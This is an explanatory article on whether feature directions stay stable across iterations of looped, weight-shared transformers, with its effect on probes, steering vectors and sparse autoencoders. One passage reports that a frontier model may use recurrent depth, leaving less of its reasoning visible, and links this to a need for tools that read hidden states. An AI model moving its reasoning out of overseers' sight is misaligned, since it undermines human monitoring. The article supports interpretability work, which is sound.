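# Do features keep their directions across the iterations of a looped, weight-shared network?

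## Looped networks and the directions that carry features

A looped network sends its data through the same group of neural network layers several times before it produces an output. Most language models are transformers whose layers each have their own weights, or learned numbers, and run once. A looped transformer reuses some or all of its weights, so it can compute for longer without needing more weights. Researchers also call such networks recurrent-depth or weight-tied.

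Looping makes it harder to work out what a network is computing. Many methods for inspecting a network assume that it represents a given property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, in one fixed way. A looped network processes that property with the same layers repeatedly, and it is an open question whether the representation stays the same across iterations.

### The state and the loop

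A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector for each one. In the recent models described below, each vector is a list of a few thousand numbers. This vector is the state, usually called the residual stream in the technical literature. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, followed by a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Both parts compute an update from the state and add it to the state, so the old state carries over unless something cancels it. Layers also contain normalisation steps, which rescale a vector to a standard size. Designers differ over where to put these steps, and the choice matters a good deal in a loop.

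The shared block is the group of layers that the network runs repeatedly, and one complete pass through it is an iteration. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, a survey of the field, write the basic loop as three equations. With the input added to the middle one, for the designs that need it there, they become:

h_0 = P(x)

h_{r+1} = F(h_r, x), for r = 0, 1, …, R − 1

y = G(h_R)

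Here x is the text, h_r is the state after r iterations, F is the shared block, R is the number of iterations and y is the prediction. P prepares the first state, and G turns the last state into an output. Either may contain ordinary layers that run once, called the prelude (before the loop) and the coda (after it). F has no subscript r because its weights are the same in every iteration. In most designs, only the state changes from one iteration to the next.

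Some networks use input injection, in which the shared block F receives the encoded text from the prelude along with the current state at every iteration. Others give F the encoded text only at the start, so later iterations can access it only through the state.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls each execution of a layer a virtual layer. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues) describes Huginn-0125, a model with two prelude layers, four layers in the shared block and two coda layers. At 32 iterations, those eight layers make 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 virtual layers. Specifying a place in such a network requires both the layer and the iteration, because the third layer of the block, for example, has the same weights at iterations 5 and 20 but generally different states.

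### The main designs, 2018 to 2026

Modern work on looped networks starts with *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018), which aimed to build a transformer that could handle inputs longer than those in its training data. Transformers were known to do poorly on such inputs, even in tasks as simple as copying a string. The network applies a single layer repeatedly. Before each step, it adds a signal that encodes the token's position and the step number, which gives the layer a direct cue to how far the loop has run. An optional mechanism lets each token stop early. On a set of question-answering puzzles, tokens took 2.3 steps on average when the answer depended on one fact and 3.8 when it depended on three.

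A year later, in *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) reused one layer's weights to save memory. ALBERT is a version of BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. With shared weights and a smaller table of word vectors, the 24-layer ALBERT-large has 18 million parameters, against 334 million for BERT-large. Its depth is fixed, and they did not present it as a reasoning device, but they measured how far each layer moves the state and reported that the states oscillate and do not settle.

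*Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019) replaces the loop with a standard root-finding algorithm. If repeating a layer forever would bring the state to a fixed point z*, the algorithm can find it directly by solving z* = f(z*; x). Training doesn't need the steps that led to the solution, which cut memory use by up to 88% in the paper's experiments. The fixed point is therefore the one natural state to examine when interpreting the model. Testing whether features keep their directions would mean comparing the solver's intermediate estimates, which aren't needed for the output.

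Geiping and colleagues later trained Huginn-0125, a large language model with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens to see whether a model could use more computation on a hard problem without writing out more text. Its loop starts from random noise. The text enters only by injection, when an adapter matrix at the start of the block merges the current state with the prelude's output. In training, the number of iterations varied at random around a mean of 32.

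*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, which was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro has a very different design, with no prelude, coda or input injection. The whole stack of 24 layers (48 in the larger model) runs four times, for 96 or 192 virtual layers. The team began with eight iterations and halved the number after the training loss became unstable. Ouro also uses deep supervision, which requires the output of every iteration, not only the last, to predict the next token. A learned gate sets how much each iteration's prediction counts.

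An ordinary model can also be converted into a looped one. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with three small open models, including Llama-3.2-1B. They kept some early layers as the prelude and some later ones as the shared block and coda, removed the layers in between, and continued training. The retrofitted Llama that Blayney and colleagues study keeps 14 of the original 16 layers, six of them in the loop.

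Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) designed *Parcae*, the newest of these models, mainly to address instability. They rewrite the loop as h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e), where e is the prelude's output, R (here a function, not the number of iterations) is the non-linear part of the block, and the matrix A sets how much of the old state carries over. In their runs, states exploded when A could amplify them. Parcae restricts A to a diagonal matrix that can only shrink the state, and normalises e. It trained successfully at all five learning rates they tried, while an unconstrained looped model did so only at the lowest.

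| Model | Layers in shared block | Iterations in training | Input injection | Normalisation | Deep supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformer | 1 | Fixed (6 in one language model) or variable | No, but adds position and step signals | State, after each half of the layer | No |
| ALBERT | 1 | 12 or 24 | No | State, after each half of the layer | No |
| Deep equilibrium transformer | 1 | None fixed; a solver runs to a tolerance | Yes | Inside the layer | No |
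| Huginn-0125 | 4 | 32 on average | Yes | Input to each half-layer, state after each half-layer, and state after each iteration | No |
| Ouro 1.4B / 2.6B | 24 / 48 | 4 (8 at first) | No | Input and output of each half-layer, and state after each iteration | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 on average | Yes | Input to each half-layer | No |
| Parcae | 2, 4 or 6, by model size | 8 on average | Yes, normalised | Input to each half-layer | No |

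Huginn, the retrofitted models and Parcae are a middle case that the last column doesn't show. Their training loss applies only to the final iteration, but the number of iterations varies from example to example. Their codas are therefore trained to read states from many points in the loop, unlike an ALBERT output layer.

Looped models that anyone can download are becoming more common. Raschka, who writes about language-model architecture, describes one recent example, Nanbeige4.2-3B, as a stack of 22 layers that runs twice. Frontier models may also use looping. In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a method in OpenAI's Astra model that would leave less of its thinking visible. According to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, the method is recurrent depth, and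 OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use so that the model's written reasoning stays legible. Their reply did not really deny the report, but it did not describe the architecture either, and after the model's release Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still referred to "architecture rumors". He adds that looping does not by itself suppress written reasoning, since it adds computation inside the state as any extra layer would. Still, the more of a model's computation happens in the state, the more we need tools that can read it.

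### Feature directions and the tools that use them

The phrase "The keys to the cabinet" is a standard test of grammar in language models. To continue it with "are" instead of "is", a network has to keep track of the subject being plural. If the network's states for many plural subjects lie further along a certain direction v than its states for many singular ones, then v is a feature direction, a direction along which the network represents a property. Much of interpretability research assumes that networks represent a great many properties in this way, and three of its common tools depend on that assumption.

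A probe is a small classifier trained on the states of a frozen network. In its simplest form it computes a score w · h + b, where h is the state and the weights w and offset b are learned from labelled examples. Blayney and colleagues used probes of roughly this kind on multiple-choice science questions. For each candidate answer, they averaged the states over all the tokens, normalised the result and mapped it to a single number, then chose the answer with the highest number. They trained a new probe at every virtual layer, so their probe results do not depend on directions staying the same between layers. Training a probe at iteration 4 and running it at iteration 12 would introduce that dependence.

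A probe only reads the network's state, but a steering vector changes it. The researcher takes a direction v that represents a property, such as plurality, and replaces the state h with h + αv during the computation, where α sets the strength of the change. If v represents plurality to the later layers, the network should behave as though the subject were plural. A looped network runs the same layer many times, so the researcher must choose whether to add v at one iteration or at all of them. Adding the same v at every iteration makes sense only if v represents the same property each time.

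Probes and steering vectors usually start from a property chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find candidate features without being given any. It is a separate network trained to rebuild each state from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The usual form computes f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e) and then ĥ = W_d f + b_d, where ReLU sets negative values to zero and training pushes ĥ towards h while keeping few entries of f active. Each column of W_d is a candidate feature direction, and researchers try to name it by looking at the texts that make its entry in f large. Together the columns form a dictionary that may hold many thousands of directions. If features change direction between iterations, the dictionary fits only the iteration that supplied its training data.

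In the simplest case, the property lies along v at iteration 1 and along v′ at iteration 5, with an angle θ between them. A probe that measures the state along v then picks up a fraction cos θ of the signal at iteration 5, which is half at 60 degrees and zero at 90. Steering along v is weakened by the same factor, and the rest of the push goes into directions that may represent something else.

This worry is familiar from ordinary transformers, where the usual remedy is to fit a separate tool to each layer. For Huginn at 32 iterations, that would mean 132 probes, or 132 sparse autoencoders, which take far more compute to train. Running the model for more iterations would require fitting more of them. If features kept the same directions throughout the loop, nearly all of this work would be unnecessary.

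### Same weights, different states

There is good reason to expect that features might keep their directions across iterations. Attention and the feed-forward part both begin by multiplying the state by fixed matrices. If one of these matrices sends part of the state to zero at iteration 1, it also sends that part to zero at iteration 30. So if a layer has to use a feature such as plurality on every iteration, that feature has to lie where the layer's weights can pick it up each time, and the simplest way to ensure this is for it to keep the same direction.

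McLeish and colleagues rely on a broader version of this argument. They reason that even layers with different weights work in a common representation space, because every layer adds its update to the same running state, and that this makes it possible to feed a block's output back in as its input. Their results lend this some support. By training step 1,000, a looped model built from Llama layers was already gaining accuracy from extra iterations, while a looped model with random starting weights was barely above chance. But the Llama model needed that training, and its initial loss was higher than the random model's. This may mean that its layers could not at first process their own output properly. However, the conversion had removed half of Llama's layers and added a new adapter, and these changes could also explain the poor start.

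The problem with the argument is that shared weights fix the operation but not its inputs. Take a toy loop in which the block only multiplies the state by a fixed matrix A. A small change to the state along v at one iteration becomes a change along Av at the next, and along A²v at the one after. It keeps its direction only if A just stretches or shrinks v. If A rotates a plane containing v by 90 degrees, the feature points in four different directions over four iterations and then returns to its original direction, even though the weights never change.

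Real blocks differ from this toy example mostly because the old state carries over and each update only adds to it, which favours directions that stay roughly the same. How strongly it favours them depends on the architecture. In Huginn and the retrofitted models, the state passes through a full adapter matrix at the start of each iteration, which can rotate any direction. Parcae's diagonal A can rescale individual coordinates but cannot mix them. In all of these models, the loop equation also allows a layer to read the same property from one direction early in the loop and from a different one later, and the layer has enough weights to do so.

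The states differ across iterations. Huginn's first iteration works on random noise merged with the encoded text, while its thirtieth works on the product of 29 earlier passes. The coda's weights are also fixed, so its accuracy after different numbers of iterations gives a rough idea of how much the state has changed. When Geiping and colleagues stopped the loop after one iteration, the model correctly answered 34.9% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where guessing would give 25%. After 32 iterations it correctly answered 69.9%. The block may not have worked out the answers after one iteration, but the scores would be the same if some of the relevant information were already in the state, along directions that the coda does not read.

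Training also has a large effect on whether the coda can use an early state. In an early version of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model, the loss (lower is better) was 8.99 when the loop stopped after one iteration and 2.97 after eight. Prairie and colleagues then sampled the number of iterations separately for each sequence in a training batch. The loss after one iteration fell to 3.38, while the loss after eight was almost unchanged at 2.98. Both runs used the same network design, so when the coda cannot use an early state, the training recipe may be as much the cause as the loop.

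A state can also change a great deal while its feature directions stay the same. Its length may grow, or its average may shift, while plural and singular subjects remain separated along the same v. This is drift, and a tool that recentres and rescales its input can often handle it. In a change of basis, the property moves to a new direction, which rescaling cannot undo. Both make the state at iteration 20 differ from the state at iteration 5, so the distance between the two states is not enough to tell which has happened.

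## What a change of basis is and how to measure one

A state can differ between iteration 5 and iteration 20 in at least five ways. Any of them may be called drift, but only one of the five is a change of basis in the strict sense. We can't tell which has happened from one token's state, so we need to compare many tokens. Below, h_t(x) is the state of token x after t iterations.

### Five ways for a state to change

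Plurality keeps its direction v when the mean shifts or the vectors grow longer. In a shift, h_20(x) = h_5(x) + m, with the same vector m for every token. An old probe's scores then all move by w · m, so its threshold is in the wrong place but the order of the tokens stays the same. In growth, h_20(x) = c h_5(x), with c above 1.

A rotation is a pure change of basis. In a rotation, h_20(x) = Q h_5(x), where Q is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles. Plurality now lies along Qv. The network has lost no information, so a new probe trained at iteration 20 would work as well as the old one did at iteration 5, but the old probe may fail at iteration 20. Uneven stretching can also turn a direction. If a block multiplies one coordinate by 0.9 and another by 0.5, a feature that starts halfway between the two axes turns by 42 degrees in five iterations and ends up almost parallel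 to the first axis.

Nonlinear re-encoding is worse for a linear probe. Suppose a is +1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and b is +1 if the sentence is in the past tense and −1 if it is not. Two coordinates of the state are (a, b) at iteration 5 and (ab, b) at iteration 20. The network can still recover a by multiplying the two coordinates. But plural subjects are now at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and singular ones at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No straight line separates the two groups, so no linear probe can either, even one trained at iteration 20.

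Finally, the block may write new content and leave the old directions alone. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studies looped models that follow a chain of links through a permutation. It trains a separate probe for each link at each depth, and finds that the links become readable in order as the loop runs. In models with eight iterations, the answer to a four-link chain first becomes readable between iterations 4 and 8, depending on the training run. So later states hold information that earlier ones did not. But each probe worked only at the depth where it was trained, so these results don't show whether the early links kept their directions as the later ones arrived.

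### A rotation in two dimensions

A two-dimensional loop is enough to show how a state's path and its feature directions can come apart:

x_{t+1} = ρ R(60°) x_t + b

Here R(60°) rotates a vector by 60 degrees, ρ shrinks it (or keeps its length the same if ρ = 1), and b is a constant offset. From now on, R means a rotation, not the number of iterations.

With ρ = 1, b = (1, 0) and a starting state of (0, 0), the state moves to (1, 0), (1.5, 0.87), (1, 1.73), (0, 1.73) and (−0.5, 0.87), then returns to (0, 0) on the sixth iteration. These six points are the corners of a hexagon centered on the map's fixed point, (0.5, 0.87).

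Suppose a second token starts at v, and that the first token is singular and the second plural. The gap between them is then the plurality feature. Both tokens receive the same push b, which cancels when we subtract one state from the other. The gap therefore follows d_{t+1} = ρ R(60°) d_t and turns by 60 degrees at every iteration. The cosine between the original direction and the current one is 0.5 after one iteration, −0.5 after two and −1 after three. A probe fitted at the start would get every answer wrong at iteration 3 and every answer right at iteration 6.

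In *Rotate the Loop*, Zemtsov, Klepach and colleagues (2026) prove the general version for any number of dimensions, as groundwork for a looped model with a built-in rotation. If a loop keeps applying the same scaled rotation, the cosine between a vector at two different iterations depends only on how many iterations separate them. If the loop instead keeps applying a matrix that stretches one direction more than all others, almost every vector eventually aligns with that direction.

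With ρ = 0.8, each state spirals into a fixed point. The gap still turns by 60 degrees per iteration, but it shrinks to about a quarter of its length after six iterations, and the two tokens soon become indistinguishable. Input injection can keep them distinguishable. If the encoded text makes the push differ between the tokens by u = (1, 0) at every iteration, and both start from the same state, the gap converges to a nonzero fixed point. It points at 0, 26, 49, 66, 68 and 49 degrees over the first six iterations and eventually settles at 49, so the feature changes direction early in the loop and then stops turning.

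A state can also move in a circle without any change of basis. For example, the loop could have a third coordinate that encodes plurality and that the map leaves unchanged. If the singular and plural tokens start at the same point in the plane and ρ = 1, both move around the hexagon in step. The difference between them stays on the third axis, so one probe works at every iteration. Each token's path in the plane is the same as before, so you can't tell from that path alone whether the feature is turning.

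### Why shared weights make a turning basis costly

The case for expecting stable directions in a looped network rests partly on symmetry. In a network with unshared weights, the choice of directions is somewhat arbitrary. Let layer t compute F_t, and suppose we rotate the state that enters it by R_t. If we also replace F_t with

R_{t+1} F_t R_t⁻¹

then the new layer undoes the rotation on its input, does its old work, and applies the next rotation to its output. The predictions stay the same. Every layer has its own weights and could absorb its own pair of rotations, so nothing in the network's output favours plurality keeping one direction from layer 5 to layer 6.

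A looped network has only one F, so R_{t+1} F R_t⁻¹ must be the same map for every t. A constant rotation meets this condition. For a rotation that turns steadily, R_t = Sᵗ, the condition reduces to SF = FS. This means the block must commute with the rotation, so that rotating the state before running the block gives the same result as rotating it afterward. A trained block's matrices pick out particular directions, so it probably commutes with very few rotations, apart from those among directions that it neither reads nor writes. The two-dimensional loop with b = 0 is an exception because its block is itself a scaled rotation, so the state only shrinks when measured in axes that turn with it.

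This argument overstates the freedom of unshared transformers, because it leaves out the old state that carries over from layer to layer. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024), which compresses language models, proves that a transformer with a simple kind of normalisation gives identical outputs if one rotation applies to everything that reads or writes the state. But the states at different blocks did not line up, so the method uses a different rotation at each block. This requires an extra matrix, Q_{ℓ−1}ᵀQ_ℓ, in the path that carries the old state forward. Ordinary transformers have no such matrix. *ARO* (2026) also states that the exact symmetry requires the word vectors, all the layers and the output layer to share one rotation.

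So an unshared transformer also has some pressure to keep its directions, and it differs from looped networks, but less than the basic argument implies.

Symmetry also doesn't rule out a useful rotation. A block might move a partial result into other directions so that the next iteration can write to the original ones, and training would then reinforce the rotation. Shared weights remove arbitrary rotations, where directions differ between depths only because nothing constrained them to match.

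### Normalisation and preferred axes

Whether a state has natural axes affects both the symmetry argument and the measurements. RMSNorm, the usual normalisation in recent models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. A rotation Q preserves the length of a state h, so RMSNorm(Qh) = Q RMSNorm(h). *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) gives the short proof, which holds with a single learned gain (a multiplier on the whole vector) but not with a separate gain on each coordinate.

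Most models learn a gain for each coordinate, and the effect of these gains depends on where the normalisation is. Gains on the input to a half-layer can merge into the next weight matrix, so a rotation still leaves the network's computation unchanged. Gains on the output cannot, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that a rotation then changes what the network computes. Ouro normalises these outputs, so unequal gains there would make its computation depend on the choice of coordinate axes. Parcae normalises only inputs, but its diagonal matrix A scales each coordinate separately, which has the same effect. LayerNorm, an older method, subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal.

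Training creates preferred axes as well. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a transformer with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its state. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those coordinates took extreme values. As a more general test, they measured kurtosis, which is higher when a distribution has heavier tails. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of a state should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis of the real states was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

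They mainly suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that ignores rotations had not removed the outliers. A later forum post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain gradient descent has no preferred axes. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) also finds that large learning rates set separately for each coordinate are crucial for outliers. This evidence seems fairly convincing for ordinary transformers.

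Elhage and colleagues also trained a model in which every layer read and wrote the state through its own random rotation. It performed as well as the ordinary model, so layers do not need common axes to work. The outliers nearly disappeared, which suggests that they build up when many layers compute along the same axes. A looped block computes along the same axes at every iteration, so outliers would plausibly build up there too, but these experiments did not include looped models.

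If a loop encourages outliers in this way, they will affect the measurements. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) finds that persistent outliers rescale all the other features through RMSNorm. An outlier that grew over the loop would therefore shrink every other feature in the normalised state without changing their directions.

### Measures based on distance and angle

The table shows which of the five changes alter each of the common measures.

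| Measure | Mean shift | Growth in length | Rotation | Nonlinear re-encoding | New content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cosine between states | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear CKA | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Procrustes rotation | No | No | Yes | Can distort it | Can distort it |
| Probe transfer, scored by ranking | No | No | Usually | Yes | Only if it overlaps the probe's direction |

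Step size is the distance a state moves in one iteration, relative to its length:

δ_t = ‖h_t − h_{t−1}‖ / ‖h_{t−1}‖

A value of zero means the state has stopped moving, so its basis has also stopped changing. Any of the five changes could produce a nonzero value.

The cosine between successive states, h_t · h_{t−1} / (‖h_t‖ ‖h_{t−1}‖), ignores length but depends heavily on whatever the states have in common. In the hexagon example, successive states have a cosine of 0.87 even though the feature turns by 60 degrees, which is a cosine of 0.5. Outliers can inflate the cosine further. If two states share one coordinate that holds 90% of their squared length, their cosine is 0.9 even when their other coordinates are perpendicular.

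*Loop-μP* (2026) measures the cosine similarity between the changes that different iterations make, h_t − h_{t−1}, in looped models with eight iterations. Every pair of changes is positively correlated, except for pairs that include the last iteration. In a 48-layer model without weight sharing, the similarity fades as layers get further apart. The looped block evidently keeps pushing states in related directions. Either a steady shift of the mean or new content accumulating along fixed directions would produce this pattern.

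A better method is to compare the feature directions themselves. Let v_t be the average state of plural subjects at iteration t minus the average state of singular ones. Mean shifts and changes in length do not affect the cosine between v_i and v_j, and this measure comes closest to the definition of a rotation. However, two noisy estimates of the same direction can also have a low cosine.

### Linear CKA and the Gated Recurrent Transformer

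Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the relations between tokens. Put the states of n tokens at iteration i into the rows of a matrix X, put the same tokens' states at iteration j into Y, and subtract the mean of each column. The linear version of the measure is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high when tokens that resemble each other at iteration i also do so at iteration j.

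If Y = XQ for a rotation Q, the similarities between tokens are the same in X and Y, because YYᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. CKA is then exactly 1, however large the rotation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) wanted this property in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* because they were comparing separately trained networks, whose axes had no reason to match. But CKA can't show whether a probe trained on X will work on Y, because that depends on the rotation, which CKA ignores.

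*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) shows how large a difference CKA can fail to detect. The study matches sentences between language models that each learned a different language. Comparing the raw states finds the right translation 0.2% of the time. Applying a single rotation to one model's states raises this to 88.7%, but does not change CKA.

*Gated Recurrent Transformers* (Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi, 2026) reports CKA between the states of a looped model that runs five shared layers six times. A learned gate in the loop sets how much of the old state to keep in each coordinate. CKA between the prelude's output and the state after iteration 1 was 0.996. Between either of these and the later states it was only about 0.33 to 0.65, while the later states had a CKA of at least 0.907 with one another. Hegazy and colleagues call the break between iterations 1 and 2 a phase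 transition.

CKA shows almost no change at iteration 1, a large change at iteration 2 and small changes after that. But by other measurements of the same model, iteration 1 moved the state furthest and reduced the loss most. The relative step size fell steadily from 0.324 at iteration 1 to 0.112 at iteration 6, and the cosine between successive states rose from 0.94 to 0.99. The prediction loss was 5.29 when the coda read the prelude's output directly, 3.77 after one iteration and 3.14 after two.

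Iteration 1 may have mainly shifted, rescaled or rotated the states, none of which changes CKA. It may instead have written useful information along low-variance directions, which have little effect on CKA. The published numbers are consistent with either explanation.

The low CKA values are ambiguous in a different way. Suppose a state holds one property, and the block then adds an unrelated one along a perpendicular direction, with 2.9 times the variance. CKA falls to 1/√(1 + 2.9²), or about 0.33, although the original feature has kept its direction. The values above 0.907 among later iterations would be the same if all the features had rotated together. The cosines of up to 0.99 make a large rotation of the whole state unlikely, but a feature that accounts for only a small part of the state's length could still rotate by a large angle.

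### Procrustes alignment

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation that CKA ignores. Let A and B hold the centred states of the same tokens at two iterations, one token per row. The method finds the orthogonal matrix W that minimises

‖B − AWᵀ‖²

*Rotate2Think* (2026) gives the solution, which dates from 1966. If the singular value decomposition of BᵀA is UΣVᵀ, the best matrix is W* = UVᵀ. The method suits a loop well because every token has a state at every iteration, so the states are already paired.

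A useful measure of a change of basis is how much the rotation W* helps on tokens not used to fit it. If W* works much better than leaving the states unrotated, the states have probably turned, but if the two work about equally well, there is little sign of a change of basis. Error that remains after the rotation may come from re-encoding, new content or uneven stretching. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) applies this division to an ordinary transformer by rotating each layer's states onto a target layer's and treating the remaining difference as nonlinear computation. That step assumes that logical facts stay linearly readable throughout.

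Procrustes alignment also needs a lot of data. A rotation of Ouro's 2,048 coordinates has about 2.1 million free angles, and with too few tokens the fit will find a rotation whether or not one exists. The fit also favours directions with high variance, so W* may describe the outliers well but the plurality direction badly. One can check this by applying W* to the feature direction at the first iteration and seeing whether that brings it closer to the direction at the second. Even then, W* only matches two sets of states. The transport maps discussed later trace how the block carries a small change from one to the other.

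### Training at one iteration and testing at another

The most direct test is to fit a probe for a property at iteration i, run it unchanged at iteration j, and record its accuracy M_ij for every pair of iterations. The diagonal of the resulting matrix shows how readable the property is at each iteration, and M_ij − M_jj shows how much accuracy a transferred probe loses compared with one trained at iteration j.

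*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports this matrix for three layers of a 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model. The probes ranked candidate answers to a question, and chance accuracy was 0.28. Moving a probe from iteration 1 to iteration 4 lowered its accuracy by 0.21 at layer 8, 0.13 at layer 16 and 0.11 at layer 24. These drops look like a change of basis between the first iteration and the last.

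The reverse move gives evidence against a pure rotation. At layers 16 and 24, probes from iteration 4 did about as well at iteration 1 as probes trained there, with differences of −0.021 and +0.009. A pure rotation should lower accuracy whichever way the probe is moved, because the angle is the same. Kirin therefore suggests that iteration 1 holds the same direction but only weakly, so a probe trained there estimates it badly. The low accuracy at iteration 1, 0.40 to 0.43, fits this explanation. It also leaves less room for a loss to show, though a probe pointing in an unrelated direction would still have dropped by 0.12 to 0.15. Layer 8 is less clear, since the reverse move lowered accuracy by 0.045 there. Kirin also notes that changes in scale or covariance could produce the same asymmetry.

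Someone looking only at the probes' weights might well have wrongly reported a rotation. At layers 16 and 24, the cosine between the weights from iterations 1 and 4 was about 0.55, compared with more than 0.9 for iterations 3 and 4. Kirin's results for Huginn fill in only half the matrix. A probe from iteration 1 did 0.093 worse at iteration 8 than one trained there, but without a test of the iteration 8 probe at iteration 1, the loss could come from a weak early signal or from a real change of direction.

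A probe can also transfer well when the feature's direction has changed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared ordinary language models with successors trained from them. The direction separating unsafe prompts from safe ones turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the old probes ranked the prompts almost as well as before. A probe's score depends only on movement along its weights, so a feature can turn towards dimensions in which the prompts barely vary with little effect on the probe's performance. Anyone planning to steer with the old direction would still need to measure the angle between it and the new one.

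## States that converge to a fixed point

A feature can't change direction once the states that carry it have stopped changing. Several looped networks approach a fixed point if they run long enough, and deep equilibrium models define their output as a fixed point. Anyone fitting a probe needs to know how soon the states settle and what happens to features before then.

### Deep equilibrium models train only the end point

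A deep equilibrium model makes its prediction from z*, the fixed point of its shared layer f for the input x. To find it, Bai and colleagues define g(z) = f(z; x) − z and search for the point where g is zero, using an algorithm called Broyden's method. It starts from z = 0 and repeatedly computes

z_{i+1} = z_i − α M g(z_i)

Here α is a step size and M is a running estimate of the inverse of g's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in z changes g. The solver stops when g(z_i) is close enough to zero or when it reaches its step limit.

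The intermediate estimates therefore depend on the solver as well as on the network, and so would a probe fitted at step 5. A different solver would pass through different estimates but could still end at the same z*.

Training does not constrain these estimates directly either. The loss ℓ depends only on z*, and its gradient with respect to the weights θ is

∂ℓ/∂θ = (∂ℓ/∂z*) (I − J)⁻¹ (∂f/∂θ)

where J is the Jacobian of f with respect to z, and all the derivatives are those at z*. No earlier state appears in the formula. Imagine two networks that behave identically at and around their fixed points, but one represents plurality along v at step 3 and the other along some unrelated direction. Both would make the same predictions and receive the same gradient. In practice f is smooth, so estimates very close to z* should represent features much as z* does. Further away, the training objective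 gives no reason to expect this.

Few studies have looked at the intermediate states. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied models that classify small photographs, trained on images altered to mislead them. This training acts only on the end point, and they describe the states before it as "under-regulated". Those states have the right shape for the model's final classifier, so the researchers could run it on each one. In one plotted example, the classifier's output became more certain as the solver approached the fixed point for an unaltered image, but for an altered image it stayed uncertain and the answer was wrong.

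The classifier could grow more certain because the image's class kept one direction and its signal became stronger, or because the class information started in directions that don't affect the classifier's output and then turned towards ones that do. Yang and colleagues did not try to separate these possibilities. They also included randomly chosen intermediate states in the training loss, which trains the classifier to work along the whole path, but accuracy under attack rose only slightly, from 47.6% to 48.1%.

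*Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) instead trains an additional map from any intermediate state directly to the equilibrium. A learned map can undo a rotation or a nonlinear re-encoding, so it can succeed whether or not features keep their directions.

### A resting state for every layer

Most looped language models run a block of several layers repeatedly, without a solver. The state after the whole block may converge to a fixed point. Blayney and colleagues prove that when it does, the state after each layer inside the block converges too.

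Take a block of three layers, L₁, L₂ and L₃, and a state X that the block maps to itself:

L₃(L₂(L₁(X))) = X

Applying L₁ to both sides of L₃(L₂(L₁(X))) = X gives L₁(L₃(L₂(L₁(X)))) = L₁(X). If we write Y for L₁(X), this becomes L₁(L₃(L₂(Y))) = Y, so Y is a fixed point of the same loop, entered one layer later. Applying L₂ in the same way gives a fixed point after L₂ as well. The proof works for any number of layers, and it still works with input injection because the injected input is the same at every iteration.

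These resting states generally differ from one another. Suppose a block acts on a single number, and its first layer computes 0.5x + 1 and its second computes 0.5x. As the block repeats, the number settles at 1.33 after the first layer and 0.67 after the second, so each layer receives the same input every time. Blayney and colleagues call such a set of resting states cyclic fixed points.

They also prove a limit on how fast attention can change. An attention pattern is the table of weights that sets how much each token draws on the others. For a given layer, as long as its input never exceeds size c,

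change in attention pattern ≤ (cκ / √d) × change in the layer's input

where κ is the size of the product of the layer's query and key matrices, which together determine the weights, and d is the number of dimensions in an attention head. The matrices are the same at every iteration, so the factor in front is too. If the input stops changing, the attention pattern must stop changing as well.

Steady attention is poor evidence that a state has converged, because the state can keep moving along directions that don't affect the queries and keys. When Blayney and colleagues compared attention patterns over eight iterations, each layer's pattern was most similar to its own patterns at other iterations. This was true even of Ouro, whose states do not converge.

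### Which trained models settle

Blayney and colleagues tested convergence more directly by running four models for 128 iterations on 256 school mathematics problems. For each layer, they measured the distance ‖h_r − h_128‖ between the state at every earlier iteration r and the state after the 128th, which they treated as an approximate fixed point. The distance fell quickly in Huginn, a 770-million-parameter Parcae and the retrofitted Llama, but Ouro's states kept drifting.

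The distance has to be zero at iteration 128 in any model, but its early fall is fairly strong evidence that the three models settle. This evidence extends well beyond their usual training depths.

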